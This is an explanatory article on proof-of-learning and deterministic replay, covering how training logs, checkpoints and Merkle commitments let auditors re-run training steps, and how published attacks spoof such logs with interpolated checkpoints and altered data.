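# Proof-of-learning and deterministic replay: checking a training run by re-executing parts of its log

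## What does it mean to check a training run by replaying part of it?

Proof-of-learning and deterministic replay are methods for checking a developer's account of how it trained a machine-learning model. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, over thousands or millions of small steps. The developer, or trainer ("prover" in many papers), can log those steps as it goes. An outside party, the auditor (or "verifier"), can then use the log, the data and suitable hardware to rerun some of the steps and compare the resulting weights with the logged ones.

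The simplest way to verify a computation is to do it again. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) used this idea in the first scheme for verifying neural network training by recomputation. The auditor recomputes only selected steps, because redoing all of them would take about as much computation as the original training.

### A training step as a function

In its basic form, stochastic gradient descent, training repeats one rule. The trainer takes a small batch of examples and measures the model's average error on them, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. Jia and colleagues write this as

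Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁)

where Wᵢ stands for the weights after step i, L for the loss on the batch, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. The right-hand side contains only things that the trainer has before the step begins. The step is therefore a function, and whoever holds the same inputs can compute the same output.

Most optimizers in use today carry more than the weights from one step to the next, so the function needs more inputs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, a system for auditing a hired provider's work on a language model, write a step as (Sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) → Sᵢ. Here xᵢ is the batch and S is the training state, meaning everything besides the batch on which the next step depends:

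- the weights;
- the optimizer's own values, which for the common optimizer Adam are a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, with a count of the steps so far;
- the state of the random-number generator, which decides such things as which parts of the network a step switches off at random;
- the position in the schedule that raises and lowers the learning rate during the run;
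- the position in the training data.

Liu and Sharma (2026) use nearly the same form in *Training Witnesses*. They base exact replay on the observation that a compiled training step in JAX or PyTorch, two widely used software libraries, keeps no hidden state, so the list of inputs is complete.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state at a given step. Developers already save checkpoints to recover from crashes, and the optimizer values take up much of the space. Inkawhich (2018) writes in the PyTorch tutorial *Saving and Loading Models* that a checkpoint from which training can resume is often two to three times the size of the model alone. The Adam optimizer stores two extra numbers for every weight, which accounts for the upper figure.

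A checkpoint that is good enough for resuming a run may still lack information needed for an audit. In the training code documented on the Kempner Institute's *Train state* page, the default checkpoint omits the data position, so a resumed run goes back to the start of its pass through the data and may repeat a few batches. According to the page, this is usually fine because it does not hurt the loss in the long run. But an auditor who restored such a checkpoint would replay the step on the wrong batch and get the wrong weights, even if the log were honest. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model they built for outsiders to replay. To record the data position, they save the number of documents taken from each source, the number of passes through each source, the exact state of the generator that mixes the sources, and the text left over in the buffer.

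### One step by hand

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w × x for an input x. The loss on an example (x, y) is ½(wx − y)², so the gradient is (wx − y)x. The optimizer uses momentum. At each step, it replaces a running value v with half the old v plus the new gradient, then subtracts 0.1 × v from w. The training state is the pair (w, v). Training starts at w = 1 and v = 0, and the examples follow the rule y = 3x, so w should move towards 3.

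The first batch is the single example (2, 6). The model predicts 1 × 2 = 2, which is 4 too low, so the gradient is −4 × 2 = −8. The new v is half the old v plus the gradient, or 0 − 8 = −8, and the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Two more steps like this complete the log.

| Step | Batch (x, y) | Gradient | v after the step | w after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 6) | −8 | −8 | 1.8 |
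| 2 | (1, 3) | −1.2 | −5.2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | (2, 6) | −2.72 | −5.32 | 2.852 |

An auditor who wants to check step 2 restores the state after step 1, w = 1.8 and v = −8, and takes the logged batch (1, 3). The prediction is 1.8 and the gradient is −1.2, so the new v is −4 − 1.2 = −5.2 and the new w is 1.8 + 0.52 = 2.32. Both values match the log. In a replay such as this, the auditor re-executes a logged transition (the change from one state to the next) from its recorded inputs and compares the result with the record.

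If the log held only the weights, the auditor would have to guess v. Starting v at zero would give a new weight of 1.92 instead of 2.32, so an honest trainer would fail the check.

If the log falsely records the weight after step 2 as 2.5 instead of 2.32, replaying step 2 still gives 2.32, and the check fails. Step 3 fails too, because a step from w = 2.5 gives 2.96 and the log has 2.852. A more careful trainer would avoid the second mismatch by computing step 3 correctly from the false weight and logging 2.96. Step 3 would then pass, and only a replay of step 2 would reveal the false entry. Xia and colleagues make the same point about real runs, where the effects of a corrupted state can persist through the log even though every later step is correct given its altered starting point.

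The decimals in this example are exact. On real hardware, different processors round differently, so an honest replay can differ slightly from the logged weights. The auditor must either accept differences up to a tolerance δ or arrange for both machines to produce the same bits.

### Fixing the log before the check

Replaying every step would check the whole log, but it is too expensive to do routinely. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that re-executed every run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. An auditor can instead do a spot check, which replays only a sample of the logged transitions. In the three-step log above, replaying one step at random gives the auditor a one-in-three chance of catching the careful liar.

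If the auditor checks only a sampled transition, a trainer that learns which one before handing over the log can compute it honestly and invent the rest. The trainer therefore has to settle the whole log before learning the auditor's choice, and it can prove this with a cryptographic hash function. Such a function turns a file of any length into a short string, commonly of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has a practical way to find two different files with the same string. By publishing the hash of a record, the trainer makes a commitment to that record. The hash does not reveal the record, but if the trainer later changes the record, its hash will no longer match the published one. If a record is easy to guess, as the pair (1.8, −8) would be, an outsider could hash guesses until one matched. Xia and colleagues prevent this by having the trainer add 256 random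 bits to each record before hashing it.

A long run produces many records, and a Merkle tree commits the trainer to all of them with one string. Take the four states in the table as checkpoints C₀ to C₃, each stored together with the batch that led to it. The trainer hashes each one to get H₀, H₁, H₂ and H₃, and then hashes these in pairs:

- A is the hash of H₀ and H₁ together;
- B is the hash of H₂ and H₃ together;
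- the root R is the hash of A and B together.

The trainer publishes only R. When the auditor asks for step 2, the trainer hands over C₁ and C₂ in full but only the hashes H₀ and H₃ for the other two checkpoints, so C₀ and C₃ stay undisclosed. The auditor hashes C₁ and C₂, combines the results with H₀ and H₃ to get A and B, hashes those together, and compares the result with R. If the trainer has changed the weight in C₂ since publishing R, then H₂, B and the root all change. The method saves more on longer logs, because the number of hashes needed to place one record in the tree grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. Placing one checkpoint among a million takes about twenty hashes.

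In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' deep-learning runs, the scientist divides the run into segments of a fixed number of steps and records each segment's starting checkpoint, list of batches and end weights. After each epoch (one pass through the data), the scientist builds a Merkle tree over that epoch's checkpoints and enters its root in a public ledger. Segments are drawn at random only after this commitment, using a number that did not exist before it, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The scientist keeps the drawn segments and deletes the others, which limits storage to about one epoch of checkpoints. The auditor checks each drawn segment against the root, restores its starting checkpoint and reruns the steps. The auditor then measures the distance between the result and the committed end weights, relative to how far the weights moved in that segment.

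### An unaltered log and a true one

A commitment shows that nobody has changed the log since the trainer published the root, but not that the log was correct in the first place. If the trainer writes 2.5 into C₂ before hashing, the tree is still consistent, and every later comparison with R succeeds. Someone has to recompute step 2 to discover the false number.

Some proposals stop at the hashes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, a scheme for valuing the text that goes into language models, includes what it calls a proof of training ledger. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) has the trainer record which documents the batch contained, some evaluation scores and a commitment to the new weights. The auditor then makes four checks:

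- the document list matches its committed root;
- the chain of hashes is unbroken;
- the first and last commitments match the expected initial weights and the delivered model;
- the scores are consistent with the entries.

None of the four involves running a training step. A trainer could list documents that it never used and still pass all of them.

Replay checks only what the auditor re-executes. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes an audit for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting in an environment. The auditor replays every recorded move in that environment but not the updates to the model's weights, which appear only in a chain of hashes. The paper therefore explicitly makes no claims about the optimizer's state or whether the program that wrote the log recorded the run truthfully.

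Xia and colleagues tested this difference directly. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and planted three false entries in the log: a wrong loss at step 19, a wrong figure for the size of the weight change at step 35, and an update at step 51 that the trainer had skipped. They then sealed the log with these entries in it, so its hashes were valid. Of ten steps drawn at random, the auditor's program accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, step 35, where the log recorded a weight change of zero and the recomputation gave about 0.085. To reach step 35, the program restored the checkpoint from step 30 and replayed the five steps between. It stopped after that rejection, so it did not reach step 51. In separate checks of the other two false entries, it rejected both, and it accepted a log with no false entries. Sealing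 alone would not have caught any of the three, though the test was small and the researchers knew where the false entries were.

When a replay matches the log, it shows only that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded output at the steps the auditor re-executed. Confidence in the remaining steps depends on how likely the auditor's random sample was to include a false step if there were one.

### Who wants the check

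Jia and colleagues had two situations in mind. The first is an ownership dispute, in which someone steals a model's weights, or copies them after a release, and claims to have trained the model. The thief has only the final weights, while the true owner can also produce the checkpoints and batches that lead to them from a random start, and a court or its expert can replay some of those steps. The second is hired or shared training, in which a model owner spreads the work over other people's machines and wants to know that each returned a correct update, since a machine may be faulty or its operator hostile.

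*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example of training as a hired service, in which an education start-up pays a provider to adapt a 70-billion-parameter language model to its own teaching material. The provider could add misinformation to the training data, plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that particular prompts trigger), or save money by training too little. If the model behaves oddly, the start-up can call in an auditor, and a judge with very little computing power should be able to tell whether the provider or the auditor is wrong.

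The third use is to let outsiders check what a developer claims about its model. Choi and colleagues observe that customers and regulators who want to know what data a model was trained on mostly rely on the developer's word, which may be false. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applies the idea to governments and treaties. Developers would keep transcripts of their large training runs, and inspectors would use them to verify compliance with agreed rules, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on certain training data. His precedent is the inspection of nuclear facilities. Liu and Sharma focus on readers of research papers, who can currently test a claim about training only by repeating an expensive run.

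How strong the check must be depends on its use. A thief wants a model without paying for it, so an ownership scheme works if faking a log costs at least as much as training honestly. A developer with something to hide has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay again to conceal what went into it. Choi and colleagues therefore require a check that withstands any computationally feasible cheating strategy, however much it costs, and they concede that their own tools do not provably meet that standard. The start-up supplies its own data and knows what it ordered, whereas a regulator or a rival government may have to judge a run whose data and weights the developer wants to keep secret. The question then is whether spot checks can turn a log from a developer whose claims are in doubt into evidence that others can check for themselves.

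## How does proof-of-learning work?

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning mainly to catch someone who claims a model without having trained it. They set two requirements on cost, counting both computation and storage:

expected cost of checking ≤ expected cost of training ≤ expected cost of faking

The second inequality does not make faking impossible. A thief can still redo the training and submit the log of that run, which would pass. Jia and colleagues accept this case because the stolen weights would then have saved the thief nothing.

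In their threat model, the thief has the final weights, the architecture (how the network's layers fit together), the loss, the optimizer and its settings, and the whole training dataset, which the thief may also alter. The thief lacks only the randomness of the original run: the initial weights, the order in which the trainer shuffled the examples into batches, the random seeds, and the small rounding differences that the hardware introduced. The thief might try to rebuild the owner's log exactly, find another valid sequence of training steps that produces the same weights, write an invalid log that still passes verification, or change the model slightly and claim the changed copy.

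The auditor, on the other hand, is assumed to be honest. *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (2022), a post on the cleverhans research group's blog, describes the auditor as a trusted third party. Only the auditor can read the log, so everyone else has to accept the auditor's verdict.

### What the trainer records

The log has four parts:

- **W**, the model's weights at intervals during training;
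- **I**, the indices of the examples in each batch, which identify them within the dataset;
- **H**, a hash of each batch's data, which the paper calls a signature;
- **A**, auxiliary information, such as the architecture, the loss, the optimizer and settings like the learning rate.

The hashes in H fix the data in advance. Without them, a cheat could write down a series of checkpoints and, once the auditor asked for the data, look for examples that lead from one checkpoint to the next.

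At the start of each epoch, the training program shuffles the dataset into batches. At every step, it updates the weights and logs the batch's indices and hash, along with the current settings. It saves the weights only every k steps, where k is the checkpointing interval. An auditor therefore has to recompute k steps to get from one checkpoint to the next.

When training ends, the trainer encrypts the log with the auditor's public key, so only the auditor can read it. The trainer then signs the encrypted log with its own private key and timestamps it or publishes it in a public ledger. The encryption prevents a thief from copying the log, and the timestamp prevents a thief from claiming to have published it first.

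The code that Jia and colleagues released implements only part of this. It computes one hash over the whole dataset instead of one per batch, and it does not encrypt, sign or timestamp anything. The paper's algorithm saves only the weights at each interval, but the code's checkpoints also include the optimizer's values and the state of the learning-rate schedule. The code uses momentum to train the networks from the paper's main experiments, so a replay from the weights alone would go wrong as it did in the three-step example above.

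### How the auditor checks the log

The auditor works through the log as follows:

1. Verify the trainer's signature and decrypt the log.
2. Check where the initial weights came from.
3. For each epoch, measure the distance between every two consecutive checkpoints and rank these updates by size.
4. Take the Q largest updates in the epoch. For each one, load the earlier checkpoint, check the data against the logged hash, and run the k training steps.
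5. Compare the result with the later checkpoint in the log. If the distance is greater than the tolerance δ for any of the updates, reject the whole log.

The second step checks any claim that training started from random weights. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. Jia and colleagues therefore require a trainer who claims a random start to name the distribution that the initial weights came from, which must be on a public list of standard ones. The auditor then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the initial weights in each layer with the claimed distribution. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the claim is true. The auditor rejects the log if the p-value for any layer is below a chosen threshold.

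The test is so sensitive to training that a fully trained model would have no chance of passing as a random start. Jia and colleagues applied it with a threshold of 0.01 to two image-recognition networks. The smaller one failed after seven training steps on average and the larger one after a single step, when both still did barely better than random guessing.

An honest trainer can also fail. If the auditor tests each of a network's twenty independent layers at a significance level of 0.01, a genuine random start fails at least one test about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). Jia and colleagues recommend correcting the threshold for multiple tests only where the layers are not independent, but independent layers need a correction too.

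Developers often train an existing model further instead of starting from random weights. In that case, the trainer must supply an earlier log that accounts for the starting weights. If that log also starts from an existing model, that model needs a log too, and so on back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. An auditor who has already checked an earlier log can look up the result. The probability that the whole chain passes is the product of the probabilities for its logs. If each honest log passes 95% of the time, a chain of five passes only 77% of the time.

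### What storage and checking cost

Let E be the number of epochs, S the number of steps in each epoch and |W| the size of one saved set of weights. The trainer then saves E·S/k checkpoints, and the log takes up

storage = (E·S/k) · |W|

The auditor replays Q updates in each of E epochs, and each update takes k steps. If one step takes C units of compute, the whole check takes O(E·Q·k·C) units.

The smaller network in the experiments, ResNet-20, gives a concrete case. Jia and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. It has about 270,000 weights, according to Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. At four bytes per weight, one set takes up about 1.08 megabytes. If the auditor replays only the largest update in each epoch (Q = 1), the costs are:

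| Interval k | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps replayed | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.26% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 7,800 | 10% |
| 390 (once per epoch) | 200 | 0.22 GB | 78,000 | 100% |

For a given Q, cutting storage to a tenth means checking takes ten times as much computation. Jia and colleagues stress that developers commonly save a checkpoint once per epoch anyway, so a trainer can produce a log with no extra storage. But at that interval each epoch contains just one update, and the auditor has to repeat the entire training run to check every update. With the released code's default settings, k = 100 and Q = 2, the auditor replays about half of the training if there are 390 steps per epoch.

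Storage also depends on what each checkpoint contains. Jia and colleagues halve it by saving each weight in two bytes instead of four, which they say introduces very little error. Momentum adds one number per weight, so including it doubles the checkpoint's size.

They also considered storing hashes instead of the weights, linked as in a Merkle tree, which would save far more space. They decided against it because the auditor's replayed weights differ slightly from the trainer's and so give a completely different hash. The auditor needs the checkpoint itself to measure the distance between the two sets of weights.

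A trainer with private data can withhold it until the auditor asks for particular batches. This protects less than one might expect, because training goes through the same examples again in every epoch. Jia and colleagues calculate the share of the dataset that the auditor can expect to see as

1 − (1 − Q·k/S)ᴱ

For the run in the table, this comes to about 40% of the dataset at k = 1, although the auditor replays only 0.26% of the steps. At k = 39, it is nearly 100%. The share is this high because the run goes through the dataset repeatedly. In a run with only one epoch, replaying 10% of the steps would reveal 10% of the examples.

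### How close a replay comes to the log

To set a tolerance, the auditor has to know how far an honest replay can differ from the log. Jia and colleagues call the distance between the replayed and the logged weights the reproduction error. They judge its size against a reference distance, d_ref, which is the average distance between two models that have the same architecture and training data but different initial weights and different batches. Two models that far apart are unrelated for the purposes of the check. The tolerance has to lie between the two:

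largest reproduction error < δ < d_ref

They measured both for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and for the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each dataset has 50,000 training images. The table gives the reproduction error as a fraction of the reference distance, using ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of weights:

| What they replayed | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
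|---|---|---|
| One step at a time (k = 1) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run from its start | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

The whole-run replays used the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order as the original. Even so, the ResNet-20 replay ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be, because small errors from each step accumulated over 78,000 steps. An auditor who repeated the whole run and compared only the final weights could not tell an honest trainer from a dishonest one. Restarting from the logged weights at each checkpoint stops the error from building up.

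The third row gives the results with PyTorch's deterministic operations switched on, a setting intended to make repeated runs agree. This setting cut the error for ResNet-20 by about 40% but did not reduce it for ResNet-50. It also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. In 2021, comparing short stretches within a tolerance therefore looked better than trying to make the whole run repeat exactly.

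The error grows with k, so an auditor who wants to replay longer stretches must accept a larger δ. With one checkpoint per epoch, Jia and colleagues found an error well below that of replaying the whole run. For ResNet-20, it was also below the 0.569 measured with deterministic operations. The learning rate had little effect on the error until they raised it to 1, where training becomes unstable and a tiny difference can grow within a few steps.

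Jia, Yaghini and colleagues wanted a check that also works when the auditor's hardware differs from the trainer's. But they do not name the GPUs (the processors that do most of the computation in training) used for these measurements, so the figures don't show how much results would differ between two kinds of GPU. Some of the measured error may come from random changes to the training images rather than from hardware. The released code crops and flips the images at random but does not save the state of the random-number generator, so a replay uses slightly different versions of them. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), their blog post on the scheme, describes this as the code for all their experiments. If that code produced these measurements, a log with the complete training state would have given smaller errors.

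### Choosing the tolerance

The reproduction error and the reference distance d_ref are far apart, and Jia and colleagues give more than one rule for choosing δ between them. In their blog post, they set δ about two orders of magnitude below d_ref, which for ResNet-20 at k = 1 is roughly ten times the largest honest error. The default in their code is much looser. For straight-line distance it is 10, which is 14% of ResNet-20's reference distance of 71.4. The code also limits three other measures of distance, and some of those limits are tighter.

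The paper suggests another rule of thumb, which is to set δ to the average size of a few training updates. This is risky at k = 1. If δ is as large as an ordinary update, a log could record no change in the weights over an ordinary step, and the replay would still be within the tolerance.

A tight δ can also make an honest log fail, because the log passes only if every replay does. With one replay in each of 200 epochs and a 99.9% chance of passing each, an honest trainer would pass the check only about 82% of the time. The right value depends on the hardware, the architecture, the data, the training settings and k. Jia and colleagues say the auditor should calibrate δ before checking begins, or the law could prescribe acceptable ranges.

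### Why faking a log looked as hard as training

A thief has the final weights and needs a believable history for them. One approach is to work backwards from the end. The checkpoint before the last must satisfy

Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁) = 0

where the thief knows Wₜ and wants Wₜ₋₁. The difficulty is that the gradient depends on the unknown weights. In the one-weight model from earlier, this is still easy. Without momentum, a step on the batch (2, 6) turns w into 0.6w + 1.2, so a thief who sees 1.8 can solve for the previous weight and get 1. A deep network has no known formula of this kind. The thief has to guess the earlier weights, compute the gradient there, see how far off the result is and guess again. Every guess costs about as much as a training step, so going back one step costs at least as much as going forward one.

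Jia and colleagues also argue that randomness in training leaves a thief almost no chance of recovering the owner's exact path. They model hardware noise as a small, independent random term added to the weights at each step. The run's entropy, a measure of the information needed to describe its path, then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Working backwards adds at least as much uncertainty. They therefore describe the intermediate weights as secret information that only the real trainer has. The argument does not rule out a thief finding a different path that also passes, and for that case they rely on the amount of computation that inversion requires.

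They tested inversion on LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits. Starting from weights after five epochs of training, they ran 50 steps backwards with a standard equation solver and repeated the experiment 35 times. The solver needed at least ten times as many gradient computations as training did. A higher learning rate would let a thief take fewer, larger steps, but above 0.0001 the error grew quickly after a few steps and the resulting log was invalid.

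Inversion did no better on the two larger networks. Over 50 inverted steps, the reproduction error reached 0.048 of the reference distance for ResNet-20 and 0.016 for ResNet-50, many times the error of a single honest step. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.01 of the reference distance would reject both. Jia and colleagues also trained each network for 50 steps and then inverted all 50 to see whether the resulting weights would resemble a random initialization. The lowest p-value across the layers was practically zero for both networks, so the initialization test would have rejected them.

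None of this is a proof. Jia and colleagues conjecture that inverting a run with numerical equation solvers always takes at least as much computation as training, and Fang and colleagues later call the underlying idea a hypothesis. The conjecture covers only a thief who solves for the earlier weights one step at a time, but the second cost requirement, which it supports, has to hold for every way of producing a log that passes.

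### Why the auditor replays the largest updates

A thief can also work forwards, and the method that takes the least compute is to join two genuine logs. The thief trains a new network of the same architecture for a short time from a random start, and separately trains the stolen model a little further, logging both runs. The joined log begins with a valid random start and ends with a working model. Every step in it is genuine except the jump from the new network to the stolen one.

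Random spot checks would probably miss a single false step. In the setup that Jia and colleagues tested, an auditor who replayed 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump. But the jump connects two unrelated models, so it is about as long as the reference distance and far larger than any genuine update. Genuine updates tend to be small because moving the weights too far in one step overshoots. An auditor who replays only the largest update in each epoch also replays 200 steps, but is certain to include the jump.

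The thief could try to shrink the jump by steering the new network towards the stolen weights, for instance by adding a penalty to the loss for distance from them. This fails because the auditor would need the final weights to compute that loss at the first step, when an honest trainer could not yet have them. Jia and colleagues also considered hiding the penalty in specially made training examples, but found that the usual gradient methods cannot produce such examples and that the alternatives took far more computation than training.

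They acknowledge a weakness in the selection rule. A cheat who knows Q can train with a very large learning rate for Q steps in each epoch. These updates are the largest, so the auditor replays them instead of the false one, and they pass because they are genuine. They suggest using a larger Q, adding some random replays, or regularly testing the model's accuracy, which such large updates would probably damage. They did not test any of these remedies against a cheat who knew the rule, and other researchers soon found spoofs that took less computation than training.

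## How can a proof-of-learning be faked?

Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who holds only the final weights must do at least as much computation as an honest trainer to write a log that passes the check. Two groups of researchers soon reported spoofs that need less. Most of the steps in their logs never took place, but the logs pass because the auditor tolerates small differences in the weights and chooses which steps to check by a rule that the thief knows. Neither group found a quick way to run training backwards; the original argument relied on this being hard.

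### When an empty step falls within the tolerance

An auditor who accepts differences up to δ assumes that a false step will miss the next logged checkpoint by more than δ. This assumption fails if neighbouring checkpoints are closer together than δ. In that case, a step that doesn't change the weights at all still ends within δ of the next checkpoint, so the auditor accepts it.

In the one-weight model from earlier, training took the weight from 1 to 2.852. Suppose a thief knows only the final value, and the auditor's tolerance is 0.5. The thief writes down five evenly spaced checkpoints, 1, 1.463, 1.926, 2.389 and 2.852, and logs a learning rate so close to zero that no step moves the weight. When the auditor replays the first step, the result is 1 instead of 1.463, but the difference of 0.463 is within the tolerance. The other three steps pass for the same reason, so the auditor accepts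 the log as a training run from an acceptable start to the stolen weight, even though the thief did no training.

The same arithmetic applies to ResNet-20, the smaller network in Jia and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the thief's random starting weights are a distance of 71.4 from the stolen ones, which is typical for two unrelated models of this kind. The thief divides the straight line between them into equal segments, one for each checkpointing interval in a log of 78,000 steps.

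| Interval k | Number of gaps | Length of each gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 0.0009 |
| 39 | 2,000 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 780 | 0.092 |
| 390 | 200 | 0.36 |

An honest replay of a single step can differ from the log by 0.001 of the reference distance, or about 0.07. The auditor has to set δ above that, or honest trainers will fail. But at k = 1 the thief's gaps are nearly eighty times smaller than this error, so no fixed tolerance can accept the honest steps and reject the empty ones.

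### Altering the data to match the log

Zhang, Liu and colleagues published the first spoofs in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, with small changes that make a model misclassify it. Zhang and colleagues made similar changes to training data to control how a training step changes the weights. They relied on the original threat model, which lets the thief alter the training data, and they assumed that the auditor does not know the dataset in advance.

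In Attack I, the thief trains a new network honestly for a while, then alters one batch so that a single training step produces the stolen weights. This did not work in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The spoof took about as much computing time as honest training, and on CIFAR-10 it still missed by 0.28 of the reference distance, compared with 0.03 for the honest log. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 0.66 and 0.33. Zhang and colleagues describe Attack I as a strawman and treat the other two as their real attacks.

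Attack II exploits the weakness in the tolerance. The thief spaces the checkpoints less than δ apart and alters each batch until its gradient almost vanishes, so a replay hardly moves the weights. In one test on CIFAR-10, the alterations cut the average squared size of the gradient from 61 to 0.12. Zhang and colleagues also shortened the distance that the checkpoints had to cover. They drew the initial weights from a permitted distribution, then arranged them in the same rank order as the stolen model's weights, with the largest value where the stolen model had its largest weight, and so on. The auditor's test on the initial weights checks only the distribution of the values, so rearranging them does not affect the result.

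Attack III alters all the batches in a checkpointing interval together, which saves computation. The auditor replays them one at a time, but the weights change so little within the interval that the result is nearly the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on the two networks that Jia and colleagues had used and on a third, ResNet-18, trained on ten classes of the larger image collection ImageNet. They set k to 100 throughout. They counted a spoof as successful if it took less time to make than the honest log and gave smaller reproduction errors on all four of the distance measures in the original scheme. A spoof with too few steps has gaps that are too wide, while one with too many costs more than training. The attacks worked between these limits:

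| Data and network | Steps in the honest log | Attack II | Attack III |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

Making the spoofs on the slowest of four GPU types took less time than honest training on the fastest. Zhang and colleagues argue that the auditor cannot detect the spoofs by requiring a minimum number of steps, because a spoof can be about as long as the real log. Their results support this for the ImageNet classes, but on CIFAR-10 the longest successful spoof has only 8% as many steps as the honest log.

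How much computation the thief saves is less certain. Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations for each step of Attack II, so a spoof of up to about 2,500 steps would take less computation than training. By their measured times, the limit on CIFAR-10 is higher, at 4,000 steps. Fang and colleagues timed the released code and found that one part of the calculation, a second derivative, took more than twenty times as long as an ordinary gradient. With the ten rounds of alteration per batch that Zhang and colleagues assume, a spoofed step would take as long as about 144 honest ones. Attack II would then save computation only for spoofs of fewer than about 540 steps, which is too few to pass on CIFAR-10.

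### Spoofs without any training

Fang and colleagues, who include all seven designers of proof-of-learning, tried to reproduce these results and could not get Attack I to work either. Their explanation is that altering an image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000 components that can take any value. This comparison is not conclusive for a batch of 128 images, which together contain more numbers than ResNet-20 has weights, but those numbers must still be whole.

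Fang and colleagues reproduced Attack II, but only with a loose tolerance. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had used k = 100 and δ = 0.1, which lets the replayed weights differ from the log by up to a tenth of the reference distance. When Fang and colleagues reduced both numbers by a factor of ten, the attack no longer converged. The gradient cannot shrink to zero, partly because standard training code adds small constants to keep the arithmetic stable. Fang and colleagues object that the auditor should choose k, not the thief. But the attack's settings were close to the defaults in the code that Jia and colleagues released, which also uses k = 100 and sets a limit on straight-line distance looser than 0.1 of the reference distance.

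Fang and colleagues then showed that the thief can use any data, without altering it. In their infinitesimal update attack, the thief interpolates between a random start and the stolen weights and logs a learning rate near zero, as in the one-weight example. They estimate that this takes at most one forward pass (running a batch through the model without computing gradients) per checkpoint. Honest training takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per step, or 300 per checkpoint at k = 100. The attack needs even less computation than one forward pass, because interpolation takes about one operation per weight, while a forward pass uses the weights for every example in the batch.

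In the experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the spoofs' errors stayed well below the limit δ, which was 0.008 of the reference distance. The auditor replayed every update in the log, so checking more of it could not have helped. The spoofs took less than a fortieth as long as the earlier attacks and, on CIFAR-100, had errors less than a tenth as large.

An auditor could stop this version of the attack by rejecting logs with an implausibly low learning rate. However, honest runs often end with a learning rate close to zero, and a thief can still use altered data to shrink the updates at an ordinary learning rate.

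### Deciding what the auditor checks

The thief writes the log and so controls the size of every update in it. An auditor who replays only the largest updates can catch a thief who joins two genuine logs with one large update, but can miss a thief who keeps the false updates small.

Jia and colleagues had foreseen this weakness. Fang and colleagues exploited it with an attack called blindfold top-Q, named after the number of updates, Q, that the auditor replays per epoch. In each epoch of the spoof, the attacker includes Q genuine updates and uses a high learning rate to make them large. The attacker fills the rest of the epoch with interpolated checkpoints that are closer together than any of the genuine ones. The auditor replays the Q largest updates, which are the genuine ones, and finds nothing wrong.

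With Q = 5, the auditor selected only genuine updates every time, but a larger Q would have exposed the false ones. If the log has a checkpoint at every step and 390 steps per epoch, the attack requires about 1.04 forward passes per step by the researchers' formula, roughly a third of the compute for honest training. Nearly all of that is their generous allowance for interpolation.

In their threat model, the thief knows both δ and Q, yet elsewhere in the paper they criticize Zhang and colleagues for assuming that the thief knows δ, since an auditor has no reason to reveal it. Keeping δ secret would help little against the infinitesimal attack, because the thief can make the gaps much smaller than any likely tolerance. Keeping Q secret would help more against the blindfold attack, which fails if the thief underestimates Q.

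### What a proof of security would need

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove proof-of-learning secure. They trace this to gaps in the theory of deep learning.

One gap concerns how much tolerance the auditor should allow for the noise in honest training. For any share of honest steps that the auditor wants to accept, there is provably a smallest tolerance that achieves it. For any share of false steps that the auditor is willing to let through, there is provably a largest tolerance. If the largest is below the smallest, no tolerance meets both requirements. The proofs do not show how to calculate either value. Calculating them would require a model of how the noise depends on the hardware, the software, the weights at that point in the run and the training settings, and no such model existed.

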